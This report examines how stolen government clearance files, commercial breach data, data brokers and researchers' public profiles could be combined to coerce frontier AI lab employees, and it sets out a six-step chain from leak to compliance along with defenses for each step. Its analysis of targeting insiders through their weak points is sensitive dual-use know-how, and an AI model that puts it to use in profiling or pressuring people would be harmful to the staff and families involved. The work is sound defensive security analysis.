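# Coercion of Frontier AI Staff Through Stolen Personal and Security-Clearance Data

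## How personal data could be turned against an AI lab employee

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Their employees work with technology that several governments want, and they cannot control much of the information that exists about their private lives. Some of it is in government personnel files that hackers have stolen. More is in leaked commercial databases, on social media, and with data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. The fear is that someone could use this material to coerce an employee by threatening harm to them, their family, their status or their reputation.

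The leak of a person's data, its use to choose or approach that person, and its use to threaten them are three separate events, though people often conflate them when discussing the problem. Leaks are common and threats may be rare, so proof that a file leaked is weak evidence that anyone used it to coerce the person it describes.

### What staff hold, and who wants it

The obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, are harder to secure because employees carry some of them in their heads. Employees also have credentials (passwords, keys, badges) and know their colleagues and the company's security arrangements, so even someone without access to the weights may know who has it. William Hannas of Georgetown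 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Winton and Jarvie (2026), in *China’s spy network in the Golden State*, that Silicon Valley also gives spies access to innovations at their earliest stages.

Foreign spying on AI labs came up on July 21, 2026, at an open hearing of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on how threats to the United States had changed since September 11, 2001. In his opening remarks, chairman Rick Crawford said that China and Russia had taken advantage of weaknesses in American counterintelligence (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking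 at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the targets had widened to include private companies.

In Defense One's account, China was the only adversary that witnesses named in connection with the labs, and nobody raised the coercion of lab staff. The fourth witness, Jones, surveyed dangers to the United States more generally in his written statement, *25 Years After 9/11*. He wrote that Chinese intelligence services intimidate members of the Chinese diaspora in the United States and that Russia runs operations meant to coerce individuals as well as governments and companies. He also counted criminal organizations among the threats to the country. His testimony supports the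 claim that these states threaten people, but leaves open whether they have threatened AI researchers.

The New York Times named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as adversaries alongside China, drawing on court records and more than 20 interviews, according to IANS's summary, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Adversaries differ in what they want and what they can threaten. A state may have police power over an employee's relatives, which criminal gangs and rival companies lack. Criminals mostly want money, so they have reason to extort a payment or sell stolen access. A competitor has the weakest reason to risk a threat, because it can usually get much of the same know-how legally by offering the employee a job.

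States also have alternatives to coercion. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, testified to the same House committee after the July hearing. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* names three main dangers to the labs: hacking, compromised insiders, and distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of a better one. An adversary that can get what it wants by distilling a model through thousands of proxy accounts has less need to frighten an engineer. But outputs reveal only what a model does, so an adversary that wants the training methods or the weights still has reason to seek out the people who work with them.

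### Insiders, recruits, dupes and impostors

This report uses "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or knowledge. That includes nearly every lab employee, and the word implies no wrongdoing. Specialists often use it more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves it for someone who abuses an organization's trust in a way that could do harm, so an engineer becomes an insider only once she acts, or intends to act, against her employer. Statistics on insiders that use this narrower definition therefore count only offenders.

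Martin and Mercer also sort offenders by how deliberately they act and by how far an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. Four situations that look alike from outside come apart on those scales:

- In coercion, the person knows what they are doing and acts because of a threat.
- In recruitment, the person knows what they are doing and acts willingly, for money, loyalty, grievance or affection.
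- In deception, the person does not know whom they are helping. Hackers whom the security firm Proofpoint linked to China posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts, as Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported. That scheme needed a plausible name and no threat at all.
- In infiltration, the adversary's own agent takes the job, sometimes under a false identity. Anthropic told investors before its November 2026 stock market listing that such applicants had already targeted it, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

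Martin and Mercer write that most known offenders turn after they join, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If that holds for AI labs, checks at hiring will miss most cases, because the debt, grievance or threat comes later.

Counterintelligence training usually groups the motives for spying into four categories: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Horace Frank, who oversaw intelligence at the Los Angeles Police Department, gave Winton and Jarvie a different list, "sex, money, ego and ambition". It omits coercion but includes sex, which can be used to coerce someone. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material while secretly setting up his own company in China, so his motives seem to have been money and ambition.

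Only one of the four motives, coercion, involves a threat, but a person's motive can change during a case. Someone who willingly takes a payment in March can be threatened with exposure in June. The payment is then the leverage, meaning the fact that makes a threat against that person credible. Analysts will record the case as "money" if they classify it by the first motive and as "coercion" if they classify it by why the person kept going, so any figure for how often insiders are coerced depends partly on this choice.

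### From exposure to compliance

For stolen data to end in a coerced employee, six things have to happen, and each of them can fail.

1. Data about the person leaks. It may be old, wrong or incomplete, and the thief may never share it with anyone who cares about AI. Records that one state's spies hold are not thereby in the hands of a criminal gang.
2. The adversary identifies the person as useful. A file from a previous career does not name the current employer, and a job title is a poor guide to what someone can open.
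3. The adversary infers a weakness. Here a fact has to become a prediction about a mind. Many people have debts or relatives abroad, and very few of them would betray an employer over it.
4. Someone makes an approach. The target may ignore it or find it odd.
5. The adversary applies pressure. The threat has to be believable, and the secret, if there is one, still has to be secret. Making the threat also shows the target what is going on, which a friendly lunch does not.
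6. The person complies. They may refuse, stall, or go to the company or the FBI. They may also give in and still fail to deliver, because a second person has to approve the transfer.

One pending case may involve the kind of inference described in the third step. US authorities allege that a Russian national stalked Palantir employees and kept a notebook assessing their strengths and weaknesses (Durns, 2026, *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*). No court has tried the charge.

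There is more evidence about the fourth step. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets and may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) lists his warning signs, which include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, and encouragement to keep things secret. He had executives in mind, but none of these signs is specific to them.

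An engineer in Google's AI division had a similar experience in 2026. According to IANS's summary of his account to the Times, a woman approached him at a New York gym, said she was from a small place in California near his own hometown, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. It "felt off", so he told Google's security team, who later said she was most likely a spy. The contact went no further, and nobody had threatened him. It is unclear from his account whether she named that hometown by chance or because she had studied records about him, and he might easily have put the same information on a public profile.

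An adversary can try many people and needs only one to comply, but every attempt also risks a report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one approach in 100 ends in compliance and 30 in 100 end in a report, and that the operation stops at whichever comes first. The chance that compliance comes first is 1 in 31, about 3 percent. If fear cuts reporting to 3 in 100, that chance rises to 1 in 4, although no employee has become more willing to comply. Real operations are less tidy, and an adversary may well survive one report. The direction of the effect still matters for coercion, because a threat works partly by keeping its victim quiet.

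### An invented engineer

Dana is a hypothetical engineer who maintains training systems at a frontier lab. She previously spent four years at a defense contractor, where she held a security clearance, meaning the government had approved her for access to classified information. To get it, she filled in the SF-86, the US questionnaire for national security positions, which covers family, foreign contacts, finances, health and conduct. She owes $80,000 from a business that failed last year, and her parents live in a country whose government pressures emigrants through their relatives.

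| Fact about Dana | Kind of record that would reveal it | What the record leaves open | Where a defender could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former clearance | Her old SF-86; a career profile | Whether she has useful access today | Compartmentalization, so that each person holds only what their work needs |
| Current job | Career profile, talks, papers | Which systems she can open | Less project detail in public; a second approver for sensitive actions |
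| Debt | Court or credit records; a lender's leaked files | Whether she is desperate or merely paying it off | Confidential financial help, and no penalty for admitting the debt |
| Parents abroad | Her old SF-86; social media; their own government's registers | How close they are, and whether that government would act | A reporting route she already trusts; limits on what she can deliver alone |

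No single record contains all the relevant information about an employee. If Dana's SF-86 was among the clearance files that hackers took from the US Office of Personnel Management in the breach disclosed in 2015, it would show her parents and her clearance, but not her lab job or her debt, which both came later. A lender's leaked file would show the debt but nothing about her work. The danger comes from combining these records, which takes effort that an adversary will make only for someone already worth targeting.

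Dana's debt mainly makes her easier to recruit, because someone can offer to pay it. It can be used to coerce her only if she has hidden it and fears what her employer would do on finding out. The lab can easily remove that fear by knowing about the debt and not punishing her for it. If the lab dismissed people over debts to reduce the risk of coercion, she would have a reason to hide hers, which would make her easier to coerce.

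Openness does far less to protect Dana's parents. Their government can threaten them whether or not the lab knows they exist, and it hardly needs a stolen American file to find its own citizens. But stolen or public data might reveal that their daughter works at an AI lab. Her employer cannot protect two people in another country, but it can make sure that she knows whom to call, that the call will not end her career, and that nobody in her position can move the model weights alone. This last measure protects the lab even if she gives in, and it may protect her too, since there is less point in threatening someone who cannot hand over the weights.

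A lab has little control over the steps that lead up to an approach, because it can't recall stolen files and its researchers will go on publishing papers and changing jobs. Most of what it can do comes after someone has approached an employee.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Breach records are the firmest evidence but the narrowest in scope. They can establish what a thief took and roughly how many people it concerned, but not whether anyone opened a particular employee's file.

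Extortion cases show that people use stolen personal data to make threats, and how victims respond. But most extortionists want money, so applying these cases to an engineer with access to model weights is an argument by analogy. Espionage cases are closer, because court papers often describe the approach, the payment and the material taken. Those papers cover only people who were caught, and an indictment is an allegation until a verdict. Many also omit how the adversary chose the person, which is the most important detail here.

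Statistics on insiders can give coercion's share of known cases, but they omit people who gave in to a threat and never told anyone. Counts of approaches also depend on people's willingness to report them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at cleared US contractors, identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, IANS notes. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so the two measures could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether the threat is growing. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex as bait, had nearly doubled in a year, but Google had also issued advice on the subject to its staff that year,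 and people report more when they know what to look for.

Defense and finance institutions have guarded against compromised staff for decades, and their practices show which precautions they think are worth paying for. Martin and Mercer want AI security to borrow from these practices, but concede that there is only limited empirical evidence that many of them work.

Lab disclosures show what a company says it does and fears. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Few company documents name this danger directly. Companies list risks for investors partly to protect themselves in court, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone has applied such pressure. Workplace studies can test whether employees who trust their employer are more willing to report trouble. But their subjects are mostly ordinary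 staff with ordinary grievances, so applying the results to someone whose parents have just been visited by the police requires a further assumption.

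## Government clearance and personnel files that have been stolen

Thieves have taken two kinds of file on US government workers. A personnel file holds what any employer keeps, such as the person's name, Social Security number, address and job. A clearance file contains much more, because it helps the government judge whether anyone could bribe or blackmail the person. An adversary could use a personnel file to find people or to write them a convincing email, while a clearance file might also contain something to threaten them with.

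### What applicants tell the government

An applicant for a security clearance fills in the SF-86, a form of well over 100 pages. Most of its questions cover the past seven or ten years. These were the main parts of the version current in 2015, with a rough judgment of how each kind of fact ages.

| Part of the form | What the applicant gives | What it can reveal | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
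| Identity | Names, birth date, Social Security number, passport, citizenships | Former names, a second nationality | Hardly at all |
| Homes, schools, jobs | About ten years of addresses and employers, with people who can confirm them | Firings and bad departures | The history stays true; the current address goes stale |
| References | Three people who know the applicant well | Whom the applicant trusted at the time | Friendships lapse |
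| Partners and relatives | Spouse, former spouses, cohabitant, parents, siblings, children, in-laws | Family abroad, and relatives who work for a foreign government | Kinship lasts; addresses change |
| Foreign contacts and activities | Close foreign friends, property or business abroad, travel | Ties the applicant may regard as private | Slowly |
| Mental health | Most treatment or counseling in the past seven years | That the person sought help | The fact lasts; the stigma may fade |
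| Police record, drugs, alcohol | Arrests, charges, illegal drug use, treatment for drinking | Conduct that family or a later employer may not know about | Small matters lose their sting |
| Money | Bankruptcy, unpaid taxes, gambling losses, overdue debts | Financial trouble | Often out of date within a few years |
| Earlier investigations | Past clearances, including any that an agency refused or revoked | A setback the person may not mention | Hardly at all |

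In its *Cyber Aware Case Study*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counts the answers about mental health, drugs, alcohol and money among "the most intimate and potentially embarrassing aspects of a person's life".

Besides reviewing the applicant's form, investigators interview employers, friends and neighbors and check with local police. Some of the records stolen in 2015 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, included the investigators' interview findings, according to OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015). An applicant knows what she wrote on the form, but she has probably never read what a neighbor told the investigator. Many of the people OPM investigated held less sensitive jobs and filled in the shorter SF-85 or SF-85P instead of the SF-86, so some people in the stolen records had disclosed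 much less about themselves.

The government already knows everything on the form, which limits its use for blackmail. An official who declared a gambling debt and received her clearance anyway has little to fear from someone who threatens to tell the security office about it. But her parents have not read the form, and neither has the AI lab that hires her ten years later and can now end her career. The remedy suggested for Dana's debt, a promise not to punish it, would work here too. Omissions are a harder problem. Lying on the form is a crime, so a debt she concealed could give an adversary more leverage than one she declared, although the stolen form alone would not reveal it.

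### The Office of Personnel Management, 2015

OPM had more than a year's warning. According to ODNI's timeline, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team told OPM in March 2014 that a third party had reported data leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder, who took manuals that amounted to a map of its systems while OPM watched. In May, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and opened a back door. OPM expelled the first intruder but did not detect the second. Clearance files, personnel files and fingerprints were then stolen between July 2014 and March 2015, and OPM noticed in April 2015. ODNI judged that requiring a second proof of identity at login would have cut off the continued access.

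The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) treated the losses as two incidents. In April 2015, it found that hackers had taken the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. While investigating that theft, it discovered in June that they had also taken background investigation records containing the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or cohabitants. Since 3.6 million people were in both sets, the total was 22.1 million. OPM announced the larger theft on July 9, 2015, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library. It put the number of stolen fingerprint records at about 1.1 million, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported 5.6 million.

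The 21.5 million figure is a count of Social Security numbers, which applicants did not have to supply for parents, siblings, friends or references. The stolen files therefore describe more than 21.5 million people, and OPM never gave the total.

The same line determined who got help. People whose Social Security numbers were stolen from the background investigation files were to receive at least three years of free credit monitoring, identity theft insurance and help restoring a stolen identity, with monitoring for their minor children. Victims of the personnel data theft got 18 months. Other relatives and friends got no such services, because OPM reasoned that their details were mostly available in directories or on social media. That was a reasonable judgment about the risk of fraud, but it gets the priorities backwards for coercion. A mother's address in an authoritarian country may be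 more useful to that country's police than her daughter's Social Security number, and credit monitoring will not detect a police visit to the mother.

Most accounts attribute the OPM theft to Chinese intelligence, with varying certainty. *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon* (Whittaker, 2026) refers to "suspected Chinese hackers". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by ODNI, describes the data as in China's possession. In February 2020, while announcing charges over another breach, then attorney general William Barr went further and listed the OPM theft among China's thefts of Americans' data. If the attribution is right, one capable state has had these files for more than a decade. OPM said in July 2015 that it had no information suggesting the data had been misused or further disseminated, and later claims that China exploited it rest on other evidence.

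### The Pentagon, the FBI and Homeland Security, 2026

The Defense Manpower Data Center keeps more than 60 million records on troops, civilian staff, contractors, retirees, veterans and military families. In September 2026 a US defense official confirmed that "a small number of unauthorized users" had accessed personal data there between October 2025 and July 2026, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The data covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026) reports that it included names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and job specialties. The intruders got in through a file transfer system that held the records unencrypted, and they went unnoticed for nine months.

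Almost everything known about that breach comes from the Pentagon itself, so the figures are fairly reliable. Whittaker wrote on October 7 that the culprits were not yet known. This makes the danger hard to judge, since a fraud ring and a foreign intelligence service would want the same files for very different purposes. The Pentagon offered victims 12 months of identity protection.

The FBI case is almost the reverse, because the thieves announced themselves and the bureau said little. On September 22, 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters defaced FBIjobs.gov, the bureau's recruitment site. *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group threatened to leak information on every agent and everyone who had ever applied for a job unless the FBI withdrew a public notice about the group. *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*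 (Sherman, 2026) points out that the notice, issued in May, had warned that the group's claims to hold sensitive data might be exaggerated. Six days after the defacement, the group said that it would not publish the data and that the affair had never been extortion but "a marketing campaign to protect our business".

That denial is hard to accept, because the group threatened to harm thousands of people to make an institution act, which is coercion even without a demand for money. But the group made its demand to the bureau, and public accounts of the breach describe no threats to individual agents over the contents of their own files, which is the kind of pressure that would matter most at an AI lab.

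What the thieves actually have is known with different degrees of confidence:

- The FBI has confirmed a security failure on a platform that an outside organization managed, after a contractor did not install a patch. Both ShinyHunters and two unnamed sources identify the platform as Oracle's PeopleSoft, but only the sources name Accenture as the organization, as Winter and Satter (2026), in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, reported. The bureau also told employees that the affected system was unclassified, and it is acting as if the thieves had every employee's personal information.
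- Reporters have seen samples. Reuters reviewed psychiatric and medical evaluation records, according to its report in The Straits Times' *ShinyHunters hackers say they stole psychiatric and medical records of FBI staff* (2026), and the FBI declined to comment on them. Winter and Satter add detailed descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence jobs and the street addresses of people who work with human sources.
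- The full extent rests on the group's word. It claimed to have 2 to 3 terabytes, covering almost all agents as well as job applicants. CBS News' *Suspected ShinyHunters hacker detained in Jordan, cooperating with FBI, sources say* notes that nobody has publicly verified its claim to have data on every employee. Whittaker thinks it likely that most of the bureau's 38,000 personnel are affected.

A promise not to publish offers little protection, because the group has already circulated the medical files to several reporters and outsiders cannot check whether it has sold or given copies to anyone else. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, told Reuters he would be shocked if Russian intelligence had not already asked for the data. This was a prediction based on experience, and he cited no evidence of a transfer. Investigators may learn more from the suspects. The FBI says that it and its partners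 have arrested "multiple subjects", and one of them, a teenager detained in Jordan on September 28, is reportedly cooperating (Greig, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*). The accusations against them have not been tried in court.

In the third leak, on October 28, 2026, activists published a searchable database of more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with names, offices, contact details and assignments. The hackers, who call themselves the Department of Peace, said they were responding to the department's increased immigration enforcement. According to The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026), the department acknowledged only a "potential breach", but reporters checked the contents with current and former officials. DHS also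 filed a takedown notice (Constantin, 2026, *DHS leak*), which suggests that the data is genuine.

*Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026) reported that the hackers said they had taken the data from a login service run by Okta, and that Okta said it had no evidence of any compromise. For the people listed, who can see the data matters more than how it was stolen. Whoever stole OPM's files has apparently not released them, but anyone with a browser could search this database, including criminals and governments too poor to run a hacking program. Its entries are much less detailed than OPM's files. They identify people and what they work on, and none of the published descriptions mentions debts, treatment or family.

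### Who at an AI lab could be in these files

Nobody has published a count of frontier lab employees in the stolen records. Producing one would require matching each lab's staff list against several agencies' notification lists, which omit people whose details appear only in someone else's file. The 22.1 million people affected by the OPM breaches were equal to about one in fifteen Americans in 2015, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for lab staff. Their share is lowered by the fact that they are probably younger than the average worker and many grew up abroad, but the labs' hiring from intelligence agencies raises it by an unknown amount.

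It is possible to say which groups could be affected, and by which breach.

| Person at a lab | OPM, 2015 | Pentagon, 2026 | FBI, 2026 | DHS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former official or cleared contractor | Highly likely, if OPM investigated them between 2000 and early 2015 | Possible, after defense work | Likely for former FBI staff, if old records were on the system | Possible, even for people who left years ago |
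| Veteran or reservist | Highly likely, on the same condition | Possible; the thieves reached about one in twenty of the center's records | Only through FBI work or an application | Only through DHS work |
| Applicant who was rejected or withdrew | Possible, if they had completed the forms | Unlikely | Possible, if the hackers' claim is true | No sign of it |
| Spouse or cohabitant | Possible, with Social Security number | Possible | Possible, as an emergency contact | No sign of it |
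| Parent, child, friend or reference | Possible, usually without a Social Security number or any notice | Possible for relatives | Possible, as an emergency contact | No sign of it |

The dates of the breach considerably reduce the number of people in the first column. OPM said a breach of people's records was "highly likely" if it had investigated them in 2000 or later, and less likely for earlier investigations. The copying stopped in March 2015. Someone who was 22 then is now in her thirties, so most engineers who came to a lab straight from university in the past few years were too young to have filed a form in time. They may still be listed on a parent's form, because applicants list their children, and OPM counted minor children among the people who might be affected. A child who was ten when a parent listed her on a 2013 form is now 23, old enough to work at a lab, and has no reason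 to think that a foreign intelligence service has her name.

Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, so a researcher on a visa will not have an SF-86 of her own. A friend's form might name her, because applicants must list close and continuing foreign contacts. The entry would give her name and nationality, perhaps her employer at the time, and probably nothing about her parents. Naturalized citizens who once held clearances are more exposed, since their own forms identify relatives who stayed in their countries of origin. The relatives' government could find them without the form, but the form links them to an American with a clearance.

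Some people in these files are likely to work on lab security teams, because former intelligence officers, FBI agents and DHS cybersecurity staff often take security jobs. Starks confirmed that the DHS database lists people who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the DHS branch that defends networks, and left years ago. A person with that background may know how a lab guards its weights but be unable to copy them, and has probably been trained to report suspicious approaches. The researchers who best understand the models are less likely to have a file of their own. Stolen government records may therefore contain the most detail about the lab employees who are best prepared for an approach, though this is inferred from career paths and nobody has checked it against the records.

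Rejected applicants are the easiest group to overlook. A machine learning engineer who applied to the FBI years ago and heard nothing back may not think the government has a file on her. If ShinyHunters does have applicants' records, hers could be among them. The amount of information in her record would probably depend on how far her application went, but the samples that reporters have described don't show how much such records contain.

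### Why old files keep their value, and what a theft proves

Hayden called the OPM data a treasure trove that would last "until the people represented by the information age off". People can change a stolen password, but not their birth date, their fingerprints or who their brother is. Whittaker spoke to someone who retired from the Air Force in the early 2000s and received a letter about the Pentagon breach more than twenty years later.

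Some stolen files become more valuable with age. In 2012, a junior analyst's clearance form was of little interest. If that analyst now runs training systems at a frontier lab, several governments would want the information in it, and a thief who kept the archive needs only her current job title to recognize its value. Her file remains in the archive after she changes careers, and her new job may be the reason someone finally looks her up.

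Hayden's remark is still too sweeping if it means that every fact in a file stays dangerous, because debts get paid and treatment for depression in 2011 may embarrass nobody by 2026. The SF-86's information about identity and family stays useful longest. It helps an adversary recognize someone, and information about relatives within the adversary's reach can also support a threat. Much of the information about conduct and money loses its value sooner, though it seems more obviously useful for blackmail.

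None of this shows that anyone has used a particular file. Investigators can often establish that data was copied from a network, because copying leaves traces there, but reading the stolen data leaves traces only on the thief's machines. When the Pentagon says it has found no evidence of misuse, it is probably right, but this reveals little about whether the data was misused. Cluley, in *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions*, objects that a lack of evidence of misuse "is not the same as 'no misuse'", and the objection is strongest for espionage. Victims of fraud eventually notice the accounts and loans opened in their names, but an intelligence officer who reads a file and decides not to approach its subject leaves nothing for the victim to find.

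An approach from a stranger does not prove that someone used the stolen file. A stranger who contacts a former official at a lab may know her brother's name. The name may be on her SF-86, but it may also be on his wedding page, and OPM argued that such details were often public. Only a detail that appears nowhere else, such as a misspelled street or a reference she has never mentioned to anyone, would point strongly to the theft. Victims and their employers rarely have the stolen copy to check against.

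Within a day of the DHS leak, Washington Post reporters used contact details from the database to telephone immigration officers and border agents in Tucson, Philadelphia and East Texas for comment. The details were accurate, and the employees they reached had not yet heard about the leak from their own agency. Someone trying to coerce these employees could have called the same numbers, but would also have needed a way to frighten them.

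## Commercial leaks, data brokers and social media

An engineer who has never applied for a security clearance has no SF-86 to steal, but companies hold much of the information the form asks for. Credit bureaus have records of her debts, her insurer has records of her medical treatment, and a nightclub may have kept a scan of her driver's license. Few American companies have reason to list her relatives and friends abroad, which is the main gap, but she may have revealed most of them herself in family photographs and birthday messages on social media.

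Commercial data is also less reliable than a clearance file, because a company that sells marketing lists may simply guess.

### What the large commercial breaches exposed

In 2017, hackers took data on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. The Record attributes the theft to the Chinese military. US prosecutors charged four of its members in 2020, but no court has tried them. The hackers mostly got names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, and Equifax said it found no sign that they had reached its main credit-reporting databases, so the common description of the breach as a theft of credit files overstates it. If the attribution is right, China has identity data on nearly half of all Americans, but the breach revealed little about who was in debt.

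Private background-check companies are the closest commercial equivalent to OPM. DISA Global Solutions, which screens job applicants and tests them for drugs, disclosed in February 2025 that an intruder had spent more than two months in its network in 2024. The breach affected over 3.3 million people and included Social Security numbers and financial account details. National Public Data, another background-check firm, confirmed a breach in 2024 after hackers advertised 2.9 billion of its records, though many were about the same people or people who had died. UnitedHealth estimated that the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, affected about 190 million people. The data included diagnoses and test results for some of them.

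A breach that came to light in September 2026 also exposed photographs. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks identity documents for banks, gun stores, car rental firms and cannabis shops, and keeps the scans in its cloud. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs found a dark web marketplace tied to Russia selling access to more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licenses. The same database held scans of 10 million identification cards, more than 3 million travel or foreign documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. Krebs confirmed the data was real by looking up his own license.

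IDScan gives a much lower figure. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company told Illinois' attorney general the breach affected 13 to 15 million people and lasted from April 1 to September 2. Both numbers could be right, since IDScan may have scanned the same regular customers many times. But the company called its estimate preliminary and did not explain it, and the hackers claimed to have been scraping its servers for a year. The marketplace vanished after Krebs published his story, and it is unclear who had bought records by then.

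A driver's license gives an adversary a face and a home address to go with a name, which makes the person easier to find and recognize. Few people would be embarrassed by their license, so it supports only a crude threat, in which the sender shows that he knows where the target lives.

### A breach at a company that serves the labs

Labs depend on recruiters, payroll firms and contractors, and an employee has no say in how well those companies protect her data. The clearest recent example is Mercor, which hires outside experts to give feedback for training AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). An intruder entered Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30, 2026, using malware hidden in LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool, and downloaded personal data, according to Mercor's letter to those affected (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026).

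The size of the loss is in dispute. Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and no employee data. Plaintiffs allege that the intruder took about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including resumes and Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of one complaint. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported that the company faced at least seven class actions by late April. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' allegations. Meta has stopped using the company, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor says that all frontier labs have increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with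 Meta's departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

Mercor's experts are contractors, and few if any of them can access a lab's model weights. They may know which skills a lab is trying to teach its models, and Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that information about customers' secret projects leaked too. A breach at a payroll firm would be worse for lab employees. Payroll records list a person's salary, bank account and home address alongside the employer's name, so a thief could see who works at an AI lab.

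### The market in personal data

Much of this information is for sale, so an adversary may not need to steal it. Data brokers collect it from public records, code inside mobile apps, and companies that sell their customers' details. They infer missing details and sort people into lists, such as heavy coffee drinkers or first responders.

In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University tested whether a foreign buyer could get such data on American troops. They searched the websites of 533 brokers and found 7,728 uses of the word "military", then contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three. They used an American web address for some purchases, and a .asia address and an internet connection in Singapore for others.

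The team paid between 12 and 32 cents per person, in batches of roughly 5,000 to 15,000 people. Other brokers advertised prices as low as one cent for larger orders. Every dataset identified people by name. One included net worth, credit rating, religion and the ages of children, and another had checkboxes for 15 health conditions. A third, which the team bought through the .asia address for about $600, flagged people with an interest in gambling.

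The sellers showed more concern about publicity than about misuse. Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. Two others wanted a nondisclosure agreement, and one asked whether the buyers planned to publish the data or show it to policymakers. Another said it would have to verify the team's identity unless they paid by wire. They did, and it sent the data without checking who they were. Sherman told The Record that the results were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign government could do, because real spies can lie and set up shell companies.

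The study covers a handful of brokers from an industry of thousands, and it shows what a foreign government could buy but offers no evidence that one did. The data may also be less useful to a blackmailer than it looks, since an "interest in gambling" could mean a ruinous habit or one weekend in Las Vegas. Still, the 2024 US National Counterintelligence Strategy warned that hostile services can use weaknesses found in health and genetic data to "target and blackmail individuals" (Uren, 2024, *America's Leaky Data Rattles the U.S. Intelligence Community*), though the passage Uren quotes gives no example of anyone doing so.

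Two federal measures have restricted data brokers' sales since the Duke study. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, forbids brokers to provide sensitive data about even one person in the United States to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 also covers Cuba and Venezuela but mostly concerns bulk sales, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans. That threshold does not apply if the seller markets the data as about current or recent government employees or contractors, including the military. Brokers that sell data covered by the rule to buyers in other foreign countries must make those buyers agree not to resell it to the six countries.

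These rules protect lab employees less than they protect soldiers. A list of 3,000 AI engineers and their bank balances would be too short to count as bulk data, and most of the engineers have never worked for the government. The 2024 act would still prohibit selling the list to a Chinese company, but an American front company could buy it by lying about its backers. Neither rule was written to stop ordinary criminals.

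### What researchers publish about themselves

The most useful facts about lab employees are where they work and on what, which they usually make public deliberately because researchers need reputations. A professional profile gives an employee's title, past jobs and often a photograph. Papers and model reports list contributors, sometimes by team, which distinguishes the people who train models from those who write policy. Public code repositories record who wrote which part and when, and conference programs show where a speaker will be on a given day.

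AI tools can collect such material quickly. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) includes a profile that one of these tools wrote about one of the study's researchers. The profile listed the person's field as AI safety, described a paper and named colleagues the tool had found on a personal website.

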